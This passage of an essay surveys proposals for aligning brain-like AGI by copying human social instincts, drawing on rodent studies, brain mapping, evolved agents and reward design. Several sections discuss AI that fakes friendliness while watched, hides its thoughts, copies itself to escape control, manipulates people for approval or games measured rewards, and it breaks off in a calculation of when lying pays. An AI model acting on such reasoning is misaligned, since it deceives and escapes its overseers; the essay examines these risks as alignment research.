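*Parenting*, a review of this research, warns against treating any group of cells as the whole explanation of a behaviour. Every brain area that earlier studies linked to parenting is also critical for other behaviours, some of which aren't social.

The isolation experiment comes closest to revealing a reward function. Its results suggest that being alone becomes more unpleasant for up to about five days and that contact with other mice gradually relieves the feeling. Liu and colleagues also found that mice need touch to tell whether they have company. An engineer could write a program from this rough description, though it leaves out how the brain tracks time alone and recognises another mouse's touch. Wanting company is also a much simpler motive than wanting a companion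 to be happy.

### Rats that help other rats

Behavioural experiments vary what one animal knows about another and measure whether the first helps the second, but they don't usually identify the cells responsible.

In Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, white rats had 12 daily sessions in which they could open a door to release a rat trapped in a narrow container. Of these rats, 10 of 12 learned to release white strangers, but only 4 of 16 learned to release strangers from a black-and-white strain. Among white rats that had previously lived with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 of 12 learned to release strangers of that strain.

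The researchers also had black-and-white mothers raise white pups from birth. As adults, 1 of 8 released white strangers, while 5 of 8 released black-and-white ones. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. Still, the results suggest that rats learn which kinds of rat to help and have no innate preference for their own strain. If rats have anything like the friend setting in Byrnes's hypothesis, living with one rat can apparently change the setting for others that resemble it.

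Later work found a less consistent pattern. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review, identified seven studies of strain and familiarity, four of which found that these made a difference. In one experiment, adolescent rats helped both groups equally, and the bias appeared only in adults.

Researchers also disagree about whether rats release a trapped rat to end its distress or just to have company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open a container, then compared how the rats behaved when it was empty and when it held a cagemate. The rats opened it faster and more often when it held a cagemate, which shows an interest in the other rat but is consistent with either motive.

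*Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (2015) avoids the problem of distress. Cristina Márquez and her colleagues let a rat in a maze choose between a side that gave food only to itself and a side that also fed a partner. Its own reward was the same either way. Rats often chose to feed the partner, but this depended on the partner showing that it was trying to get to the food. The partner's visible behavior is therefore an input that matters, and a rat could respond to it without sharing what its partner felt.

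In 2021 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues linked helping in rats to brain activity. Parts of the frontal and insular cortex were active whichever strain was trapped, but the striatum was selectively active for the familiar strain. This roughly fits the idea that rats register every rat's distress, but something else determines whether they find helping worthwhile. However, Byrnes places all of these areas in the Learning Subsystem, and the innate rule that trained them, if there is one, has not been found.

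### Why progress is slow

The relevant cell groups are tiny and deep in the brain. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression*, the mouse's attack region is about 0.7 millimetres long, 0.4 wide and between 0.2 and 0.4 high. Its volume is at most about a tenth of a cubic millimetre, in a brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. When Lin and colleagues implanted bundles of 16 fine wires to record from it, all the wires were in the right place in only 5 of 30 animals.

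There are also many such groups. In 2018 Jeffrey Moffitt and colleagues distinguished about 70 kinds of neuron in the preoptic region alone. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes describes much of the hypothalamus and brainstem as hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits, each doing something specific. Understanding one circuit helps little with understanding the next. He thinks this makes the Steering Subsystem harder to understand than the more uniform cortex.

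Findings in rodents may not fully apply to humans. Some of the circuitry is probably evolutionarily old. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* notes that electrical stimulation of the medial hypothalamus produces aggression in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys. But similar cells can have different inputs in different species. Humans have lost the working version of the gene that Wu and colleagues disabled in their mice, and most researchers think that our vomeronasal organ doesn't function. A human father must therefore use other information to recognise a baby. Closely related animals can also differ a lot. Of the six mouse strains that Liu and colleagues tested, some hardly reacted to isolation and one reacted strongly. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

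Researchers can't close this gap by repeating the mouse experiments on people, because it would be unethical to kill cells in a healthy person's hypothalamus or add genes that make those cells respond to light. Surgeons sometimes put electrodes deep in a patient's brain, but they choose the location to treat an illness. The usual alternative is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. A typical scan averages over cubes two or three millimetres wide, and even a two-millimetre cube has about 70 times the volume of the mouse's attack region. Human cell groups are larger, but many would still share a cube. Byrnes says he would happily give up 20 fMRI papers for one that traced connections between neurons.

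He also thinks the field's priorities make matters worse. In his view, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and take an interest in the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly to the learning machinery. Hunger circuits are an exception because they matter for obesity. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, revised in January 2026, he treats how the brain learns from rewards and what its reward function is as separate questions. He estimates that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on the first and practically none that directly address the second.

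This imbalance exists because a scientist who studies how rats learn needs only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. The experiment doesn't require a full list of what rats find rewarding. However, Byrnes is giving his impression, not a count of papers, and he may be too dismissive. The isolation study, for instance, is about when being alone feels bad, which is a question about the reward function.

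### Atlases and wiring maps

New tools such as cell atlases could make some of this work much faster. An atlas sorts neurons into types by the genes they use and records where each type is. Researchers can then look up a type's distinctive genes and use them to target only those cells. The isolation and reunion cells, for example, each matched a type in an existing atlas of the mouse's preoptic region.

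In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus based on 433,369 cells, which they sorted into 452 types. Most kinds of neuron had a close counterpart in mice, though there were notable exceptions, including some cells involved in appetite. These similarities make mouse experiments more useful as a guide to people, but the atlas doesn't show what the cells are connected to.

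For that, researchers need a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Asimov Press's *Barcoding Brains* calls connectomics the most ambitious way of studying healthy brains. A complete map already exists for an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse has around 70 million. The largest detailed map from a mouse covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains more than 500 million connections, but it includes none of the hypothalamus.

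In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Andrew Payne propose that the US government pay for complete maps of five small mammals' brains. The project would take five years and cost $150 million, with the first mouse brain finished by the end of year two. They say that a complete map of a mouse brain once looked likely to cost a billion dollars but could soon cost about $30 million, because of faster microscopes, chemical methods that expand brain tissue, and better software for tracing neurons. These estimates come from people with a stake in the work, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which develops the technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio.

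Others expect whole-brain mapping to take longer. In a comment on Byrnes's 2023 essay, a software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the fruit fly project wrote that a whole mouse brain might take roughly a decade, and that even this was somewhat optimistic. The engineer said the biggest bottleneck was that people still had to check the software's tracing by hand. Byrnes had written that it was "not crazy to hope" for a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. He replied that he meant only that it wasn't impossible.

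Even with a complete wiring diagram of the brain, or connectome, researchers would need experiments to find out what each circuit does with its inputs. Scientists have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't simulate the animal faithfully. Connectomes also leave out signalling molecules that drift between cells, which are especially important in the hypothalamus. Byrnes thinks connectomes would still be extremely helpful because they would give researchers a list of possible inputs to each circuit.

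### Marblestone's case

Marblestone thinks this research deserves far more money and people than it gets. He and Payne argue that AI companies train models by rewarding good outward behaviour, which may leave a model's underlying drives unchanged. They compare the result to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. Mammals have several overlapping and sometimes competing reward signals that usually keep their behaviour within bounds. No scientist has a full wiring diagram of the circuits behind these signals for any mammal.

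The five brains would come from animals with contrasting social lives. Besides a male and a female mouse, Marblestone and Payne want to map a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs, a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies, and a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates. A connection that voles have and mice lack might be related to attachment. The comparison would be only a starting point, because with a single vole, researchers couldn't tell whether an unusual connection was typical of the species or particular to that animal.

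In Asterisk, Marblestone connects this research to a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had become more hopeful about alignment because a mother's instincts let a baby influence someone much more intelligent than itself. Marblestone thinks neuroscientists could turn this idea into a research programme by finding out how the steering circuits produce maternal instincts. He also expects benefits for psychiatry, since addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may partly be faults in how the brain evaluates things. This gives governments a reason to pay for the maps even if they never help with AI.

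He says that Byrnes's ideas are far from validated in detail, and that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

Patrick Mineault and colleagues consider a wider range of ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They conclude that neuroscience may be important for AI safety and that researchers have underused it. Their suggestions include working out what the brain optimises, copying the robustness of human perception, training AI on recordings of brain activity, and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside artificial networks. Several of these could help even if no one understands compassion. The paper therefore supports spending more on neuroscience for safety, but gives weaker support to Byrnes's view that the social instincts matter most.

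### Which subsystem to study first

Byrnes argues that the order of discoveries matters as much as their speed. He hopes scientists will reverse-engineer the hypothalamus and brainstem long before the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, people could build AGI before anyone knew how to make it compassionate. He rates research on the social instincts five stars out of five and research on the details of the brain's learning algorithms minus five.

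He thinks connectomes would reveal more about the brain's instincts than about its learning algorithms. A map of an adult animal's cortex mostly shows what the animal has learned rather than how it learned, whereas the wiring of the hypothalamus is much closer to being the program for those instincts. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes most work on copying whole brains into computers, allows that connectomics might do more good than harm, because it doesn't try to reverse-engineer the learning algorithms.

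The US intelligence agencies' research arm funded the programme that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, in the hope of improving machine learning. The big advances in AI since then owe little to it, which fits Byrnes's view that such maps are unhelpful to AI developers, but people may not have worked out how to use the data yet.

Marblestone's own theory is a more serious problem for the argument. If human ability depends as much on the brain's reward functions as he thinks, work on the Steering Subsystem will advance capability too. Researchers could study compassion and not curiosity, but anyone could use a published map of the whole brain to study either.

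Byrnes's priorities also make his theory harder to check. He gives only three stars to research testing his claims about the brain, partly because some of it would come uncomfortably close to explaining how the cortex learns. He says that if those claims are wrong, readers should discard the rest of the series.

### Whether the results would come in time

If the brain-mapping project began in 2027 and met every deadline, it would finish the first mouse connectome at the end of 2028 and all five brains at the end of 2031. Researchers would then have to find the circuits, test them and work out how the human versions differ. Marblestone expects the wider effort to take more than a few years to produce results, even with large mapping projects and new research groups. Those results could arrive within the later part of Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for superintelligent brain-like AGI, but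 probably not the earlier part.

AI that doesn't resemble the brain could arrive sooner. The engineer who doubted the mapping schedule also firmly believed that people would build AGI by other means well before anyone could emulate a whole brain. Marblestone accepts that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. In that case the research would be mostly irrelevant, however quickly it went. So the case for funding it now depends on Byrnes being right that language models will fall short, and on brain-like AGI arriving late enough for neuroscientists to finish the research first.

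Money is short as well. Byrnes cites an estimate that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety, the same amount Marblestone and Payne want for five brains. He thinks technical alignment research unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1 per cent of that. A project of this size would need funding from a government or a very large donor.

Progress in AI could also speed up neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman, who work on brain mapping, argue in a 2026 essay in *Daedalus* that AI will drive much of the field's next progress, including simulations that predict how neural circuits behave. Better software could take over much of the checking that people now do by hand. It would speed up experiments on living animals less, because the animals still have to mate, raise pups or spend days alone before anyone can test them. The same software could also help researchers understand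 the cortex, so faster neuroscience wouldn't necessarily produce the discoveries in the order Byrnes wants.

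## Whether copying the instincts would be enough

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes the social-instinct route as, roughly, combining suitable social instincts with suitable life experience to give an AGI prosocial goals. He is hopeful because if humans can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI probably can too. But an AGI could be human-like in many ways without being human-like in the ways that matter. Builders might try to get around this by copying the instincts without understanding how they work.

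### Emulating a whole brain

The most literal copy would be a whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. It would copy the circuit for guilt along with the rest of the brain, so nobody would have to find that circuit first. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI "in a sense".

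*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring and building simulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Most of the expense may be in checking the results. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

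Recording neural activity is further behind. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, instruments can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times more than 25 years ago. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the wiring researchers can map and the activity they can record, and concludes that they will need better ways to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. So emulation also requires understanding how neurons work in general, but not how compassion works.

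A copy could also miss the parts of the brain that matter for social instincts. *Research Report* (2025), from the same project, defines a "whole brain" as at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. The human hypothalamus takes up well under 1 per cent of the brain, so an emulation could meet this definition without including a hypothalamus.

A perfect emulation of a human brain would still be risky. It could think much faster than any human, copy itself and edit its own mind, and it could end up with little in common with the people around it. Even if its makers chose someone whose friends all vouched for them, those friends would never have seen the person in that position. Copying only the hypothalamus and brainstem would be worse, because they rely on signals from the rest of the brain.

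### Breeding kind agents

Evolution produced social instincts without understanding them, so perhaps engineers could do the same. They could put artificial agents in groups, keep the ones that do best, vary them slightly and repeat.

In 2011 Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller did this with simulated robots that looked for food. Each robot could keep the benefit of what it found or share it with its group. The results matched Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. It says that natural selection favours helping when

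r × b > c,

where r is how closely related the two animals are, b is the benefit to the one that gets help and c is the cost to the helper. If helping costs 1 and brings the other animal 3, it pays between full siblings (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not between first cousins (⅛ × 3 = 0.375).

In a 2018 experiment, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind evolved part of a reward function, which is closer to what AGI builders would need. The agents learned to play games in which selfish behaviour left everyone worse off. In one game, some agents had to stop collecting apples and clean a river so that more apples would grow. An evolved network gave each agent extra reward that depended on how the other players were doing. The agents learned to cooperate when the researchers selected these networks by the success of the whole group, or mostly grouped cooperative agents together. They did much worse when the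 researchers grouped them at random and selected the networks by each agent's own success.

So engineers can obtain a social reward that nobody designed. But these agents evolved to help one another, whereas an AGI would have to help people. It would share no genes with them, so r would be zero and Hamilton's rule would never favour helping. Animals also help non-relatives who return the favour, but a superintelligent AGI might not need anything people could offer. Selection between groups can also produce hostility. In simulations Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published in 2007, generosity within a group and aggression toward outsiders evolved together, and neither would have survived alone.

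Critics of raising AGIs in simulated societies similarly object that the AGIs might care only about the other inhabitants. One supporter replied that this would require an oddly specific ability to distinguish simulated humans from real ones. That reply is reasonable if the inhabitants look and talk like people, but not if they are simple programs collecting apples.

Developers could avoid the problem by selecting directly for kindness to humans. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959, and within a few decades many of them whined for attention and licked their handlers. The foxes came from fur farms and may have been fairly tame to begin with, but the breeders didn't need to understand the fox hypothalamus. Unlike a fox, an AGI might work out that it was being selected for friendliness and act friendly until the developers stopped watching. Selection would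 then favour convincing pretence as much as real friendliness.

### Two arguments for trusting an AGI

Builders could trust an AGI with human-like social instincts because it resembles people, or because they understand how instincts and experience form values. Byrnes calls the first argument easy and reliable, and the second hard and fraught.

The argument from resemblance fails because the AGI will differ from people in several ways at once. Many of these differences may not matter. Running on silicon instead of cells, for example, may have no effect on a mind's values. But to tell which differences are harmless, builders need to know how values form, which is the argument from mechanism. They can rely on resemblance, even in part, only where a theory of how values form shows that it is enough.

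Even an AGI that resembled humans perfectly would be only about as trustworthy as a human being, and we trust people partly because others can stop them. An employee has colleagues, needs sleep and can go to prison. We have much less evidence about how people behave without such limits, and the history of dictators gives reason to worry.

Builders could also inspect the trained system's internals and test it in a sealed environment. Byrnes hopes these checks would provide some evidence, but doubts that they would be enough by themselves. One reader suggested simulating many agents with different strengths of each drive and comparing their behaviour. This could show which settings were fragile, but only in the situations it included and for agents no more capable than the simulated ones.

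### Editing the drives

Builders who understood the instincts could also leave some out, and spite looks like one of the easier ones to remove. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 essay, Byrnes suggests fixing the setting that runs from friend to enemy so that it always stays on the friend side. The AGI would then never find anyone's suffering rewarding. He isn't worried that it would be too soft on bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would give it enough reason to stop them.

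However, leaving spite out of an AGI could interfere with its ability to read other people. In Byrnes's proposed circuit, the brain detects someone else's feeling through the concepts it learned from its own feelings. An AGI that had never felt spite might therefore fail to recognize it in people. Byrnes says the AGI might need a very low level of spite, or need it only during training, unless engineers found another way to tell it what people feel.

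If envy is only ordinary frustration, as Byrnes now thinks, there may be no envy circuit to remove. The lust for power may involve a separate circuit that makes people enjoy being feared, and builders could omit that circuit. But power is useful for nearly any goal, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. An AGI without any love of power could still seek it to cure diseases faster.

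Some good and bad motives may be impossible to separate. Byrnes would like an AGI to follow social norms but not to chase status. He traces both, along with pride and the wish for credit, to Approval Reward, the reward people get when a friend thinks well of them. Spite might be easier to remove, if friends and enemies do involve different groups of brain cells. Byrnes also warns that other helpful and harmful drives may turn out to be "profoundly inextricable".

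### The missing part of the circuitry

If researchers understand only the fifth of the circuitry that explains most social behaviour, whether copying it would be enough depends on what the rest does. A drive that rarely affects ordinary life could still stop people from doing something terrible when they have the chance.

Researchers might, for example, work out one instinct in Byrnes's theory, Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding, but miss another, Approval Reward. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replacing humanity with something that could feel more pleasure. He thinks Approval Reward holds people back from such plans because it leads them to respect other people's wishes and take pride in being decent.

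With both drives, the result depends on their relative strength. Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong. Suppose an AGI scores each plan as

score = w × pleasure + pride,

where w is the strength of its sympathy. Ordinary help produces 1 unit of pleasure and 1 of pride. Drugging everyone produces 100 units of pleasure, but the AGI would be ashamed of it, so pride is −10. If w is 0.05, ordinary help scores 1.05 and drugging scores −5, so the AGI helps. Now suppose it invents a drug that produces 10,000 units of pleasure. Drugging everyone scores 490, and the AGI does it, although its drives are exactly the same as before.

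Byrnes argues that there should be some strength at which sympathy is useful without overwhelming everything else, since sympathy would do nothing if it were very weak and too much if it were very strong. He admits that the argument isn't watertight and that nobody knows the right strength. In the example, the safe range shrinks as the AGI becomes more capable. It might not shrink if the AGI's shame grew with the size of the wrong, as one would hope.

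Shame might also fail to prevent a gradual change. An AGI that wanted everyone drugged but also wanted to follow social norms could slowly shift the norms until people welcomed the drug. This resembles what AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, in which a system that can't use one harmful plan finds a similar one that nothing rules out. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* admits that its own, less human-like approach doesn't fully answer this worry either. Byrnes replies, more hopefully, that a far-sighted AGI would notice what it was doing to people's norms and disapprove of it.

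### Whom the AGI would care about

The instincts also have to apply to the right beings. Innate detectors for faces and voices give people a starting point, and learning extends or narrows what they care about, so that some people care about flies and others don't. An AGI that cared about too few kinds of things might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, while one that cared about too many might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

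Building such detectors for an AGI should be easy. Byrnes would tune them to humans, not animals. He expects the AGI to treat animals well to the extent that people want it to, but human preferences have not always been good for animals.

Supplying the feelings would be harder. An AGI trained without a body, perhaps mostly on videos, might have few feelings that corresponded to human ones. Its builders could try to find the concepts of human emotions inside the trained system and label them. Byrnes leans toward this approach, but he says a detailed model of human emotions and moods would help, and nobody has one.

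### Kindness without the risk of getting caught

People may be honest partly because they could get caught. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could often be certain that nobody would find out. It could also get all the approval it wanted by manipulating people into admiring it. If the wish for approval makes people behave well only when they have roughly equal power, copying it won't make an AGI kind.

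Byrnes argues both sides of this question at length. One reason for hope is that people sometimes act well because of how they would look to Jesus or even a cartoon character, whose admiration they can't win by manipulation. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for about three decades. But Lee's power had limits, and one leader is very little evidence. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the AGI develops them in a certain way.

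Byrnes describes two ways someone called Bob might come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob's friends may admire wine experts, so he wants to become one. Or Bob may love wine, admire others who share his enthusiasm and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks pride that starts from what other people admire would be dangerous in an AGI. If an AGI wants approval from a man called Hugh, it may notice that Hugh approves of honesty. But the cases where Hugh approves have only his approval in common, and the AGI can get that by just seeming honest.

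Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AGI would enjoy anyway. An AGI that disliked confusion and loved understanding things might come to take pride in being truthful, as he thinks he did. He admits he is hazy about the mechanism, which may involve a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. He also says that nobody who didn't know about humans would ever propose such a convoluted plan. The same drive could produce honesty or a talent for appearing honest, which is a strong reason to study the instincts before copying them. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment is hard" discourse seems alien*, his 2025 essay about Approval Reward, Byrnes says he didn't mean to suggest that giving an AGI Approval Reward would definitely solve the problem.

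### Competition

A company that understood the drives well enough to make an AGI more generous could also make one more selfish. Byrnes expects competition to push companies toward more selfish AGIs. A generous AGI might turn down a profitable contract that would hurt people, and a rival's AGI might accept it. Companies that set generosity a little lower would then tend to grow faster, even if nobody in the industry wanted a ruthless AGI.

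Byrnes also assumes that once one group has brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two, quite possibly within months. A kind AGI that spends its time curing cancer won't stop a careless group from building a dangerous one. His current favourite plan for dealing with this is to build an AGI that wants to understand the whole situation and tell people honestly what their options are, even when they don't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse.

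People might not believe what the AGI told them. The AGI would also have to care about the future enough to give useful advice, but not so much that it escaped and took charge. Byrnes thinks some humans manage this balance, which is some evidence that a mind can. But those humans couldn't take over the world if they tried, so they don't show that the balance would hold in an AGI that could.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

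Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the best-known call for building care for people into AI at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to CNN, he argued that people won't be able to keep AI submissive once it is much smarter than them. He said the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby, so developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He thought most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

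Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, said at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, preferred to build cooperative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He said he had long proposed a similar design, in which AI can act only to achieve objectives people give it, within built-in limits such as obedience and empathy. He compared these limits to animal instincts. But obedience is close to the submission that Hinton thought would fail.

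Later proposals differ over which instincts to copy. *Endogenous alignment* casts the AI as the child rather than the mother. This would give people more influence over what the AI came to value. Toddlers also have a strong urge to say no, but the AI's designers would presumably leave that out. In his 2026 essay, Byrnes doubts that love needs separate attention, because he thinks it relies on much the same engineering principles as sympathy and the wish for approval.

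As Hinton's analogy illustrates, someone can influence a much more capable being that cares about them. But a baby influences its mother mainly by crying, and she still decides when it sleeps and what it eats. Babies eventually grow up and make these decisions themselves, while people might never become capable enough to take over such decisions from a superintelligence. This concern is close to Li's objection.

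Maternal care is also more conditional than the analogy suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers in many species, including humans, may withdraw care when times are hard or they lack help. Animals that care for their own young often attack other animals' young. In his proposal, Hinton doesn't specify which of these features to copy, or what would make an AI treat billions of unrelated adults as its own young.

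A parental instinct also needs some signal that identifies the baby. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that have pushed the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, partly because a single cuckoo chick can sound like a whole brood of hungry warbler chicks. An AGI whose care depended on similar cues might look after anything that produced them. It might even look after recordings of contented people instead of actual people, if the recordings were easier to look after.

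## Whether aligned AGI could be built without this knowledge

Byrnes's own claim is weaker than premise 5. In a discussion with a critic, he said that understanding human social instincts "would probably be useful" for building safe and beneficial AGI, and that he wasn't presenting a plan for building one. He thought giving an AGI human-like social and moral drives might be the least bad plausible plan, but said that to defend even that claim, he would have to go through every plan that looked better and explain why he didn't believe in it.

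The critic thought this still gave instincts too much weight. If there are objective moral truths, an AGI's ability to discover and act on them might matter more than the drives it starts with. But this argument works only if knowing what is right also motivates the AGI to do it, and research on psychopaths gives little reason to count on that. The other alternatives are engineering proposals.

### Attaching value to a concept

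The designers of a controlled AGI would install its goals directly. Byrnes describes one way to do this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He says this plan is more or less what he would propose if someone published the algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow.

He starts with the example of a teenager who hears the coolest person in the world say that the moon is the best thing there is, and takes it to heart. The teenager will probably spend more time looking at the moon, collect moon-themed trading cards and strongly oppose any plan to blow it up. Their brain now gives the concept of the moon a high value, even though they haven't learned any new facts about it. Thoughts that include the concept pick up some of that value.

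As a rough model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V(thought) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here each v is the value of one concept, and each a is that concept's share of the thought. If "the moon" has a value of 10, "a poster on the wall" has a value of 0, and the two have equal shares, then the thought of a moon poster has a value of 5. (These numbers are invented.)

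Builders could try something similar with an AGI:

1. They train it until it understands a lot of human language, and so has a concept of human flourishing.
2. They look for the pattern of activity that represents this concept, for example by recording what is active when people in videos say the words.
3. They study when the pattern is active and what it connects to, to make sure it doesn't represent something else, such as people saying "human flourishing" in videos.
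4. They give the pattern a very high value and let all the other values fade, while ordinary learning gives new value to whatever helps people flourish.

None of this requires knowledge of the hypothalamus. The AGI learns the concept from human language, and its builders can inspect the trained system to find it, whereas the genome has no mechanism for finding a learned concept in a brain.

Researchers can already find some concepts inside language models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in one of the company's Claude models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, nearly every answer mentioned the bridge, and some described the model as the bridge itself. This is some evidence for the second step. But making a system think constantly about something doesn't necessarily make it want that thing to exist, and nobody has tried the fourth step on a brain-like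 AGI, because none exists.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes Byrnes's proposal as one of two that are more specific and practical than the rest. It also warns that promising but untested plans can give companies an excuse to proceed at full speed.

Byrnes himself says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. He isn't worried that the AGI would trick itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge the idea of doing so by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't be satisfied with a paper circle taped to the ceiling. He is less sure about the timing, because the builders would have to act after the AGI understood flourishing but before it was willing and able to hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself. The AGI would also come to value money and knowledge as means to human flourishing,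 and it might eventually decide to pursue them for their own sake.

The concept of "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and an AGI that knew far more than we do would run into cases where those associations conflict. For example, some people might want to alter themselves until they were barely human. Byrnes has no idea how the AGI would decide such cases, and the plan is just to hope that it decides well.

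Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Reward Function Design* (2025). If the reward function keeps adjusting an AGI's desires, they will come to fit the reward too well, including any mistakes in it. That could erode a value the builders installed by hand. But if the builders stop the adjustment, the AGI has to apply its old desires to situations nobody foresaw. He says he has no elegant solution.

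Builders might prefer an AGI that simply wanted to be helpful and accept correction, but that concept is harder to find in the AGI than the concept of flourishing, which they can find by showing it a video of flourishing. To find its concept of *itself* being sincerely helpful, they would have to observe it while it was being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending would act the same way.

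An AGI could also have a goal and still care about how it gets there. In an earlier proposal, Byrnes imagined an AGI that makes paperclips and scores each plan on two concepts:

score = a × (match to "there will be lots of paperclips") + b × (match to "the humans will remain in control")

A plan to seize power and give it back a century later would leave humans in control in the end, but it wouldn't match the second concept, which requires that they remain in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to expect a superintelligence to care only about outcomes unless someone invents a way to prevent it. One argument for this is that its other preferences would lose out as it reflected on what it wanted. Byrnes thinks that argument is probably wrong. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one, rather than treating friendship as a rule to get around. The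 builders would still have to find a way to install such a preference.

### Writing a better reward function

Another option is to write a reward function that leads an AGI to develop good values. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls on researchers to work on this directly. He points out that a tiny change to a reward function can have enormous effects. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If its programmers had swapped the two numbers, it would have become superhuman at losing.

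Earlier in 2025, Byrnes had criticised a proposal for such a reward function in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper by two leading reinforcement learning researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton. They predicted that AI would become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience rather than from human data, and they sketched a way to keep it doing what its users wanted. A neural network would turn the user's goal into a reward built from things the system could measure. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user said they were.

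In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees with the prediction but thinks the safeguard would fail. He reads the proposal as something like

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀,

where each s is a measurement and a smaller learning system chooses the weights to please the user. An AI could raise its step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the user wanted to learn Spanish, it could bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that if every combination of weights leads to something like this, a clever way of choosing between them doesn't help. He calls the set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

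On DeepMind's podcast, Silver suggested that a system aiming at human well-being and able to understand people's distress signals would change its behavior when it started to upset them, though he has said he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the system could also change the people, or force them to send happier signals.

One reader of his essay thought that human feedback would handle such examples, because an AI still forming its values would be too weak to force anyone to approve of it. People would catch its early attempts and mark them down. That may well work for crude attempts. Byrnes agrees that programmers can correct a weak system, but he thinks they can't correct one that can plan around their corrections.

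### Why rewards can teach concealment

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in use are of this kind, and he thinks they will all eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape human control.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a lie gains the AI g points and costs it f points if someone catches it, which happens with probability p. The average reward for lying is

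g − p × f.

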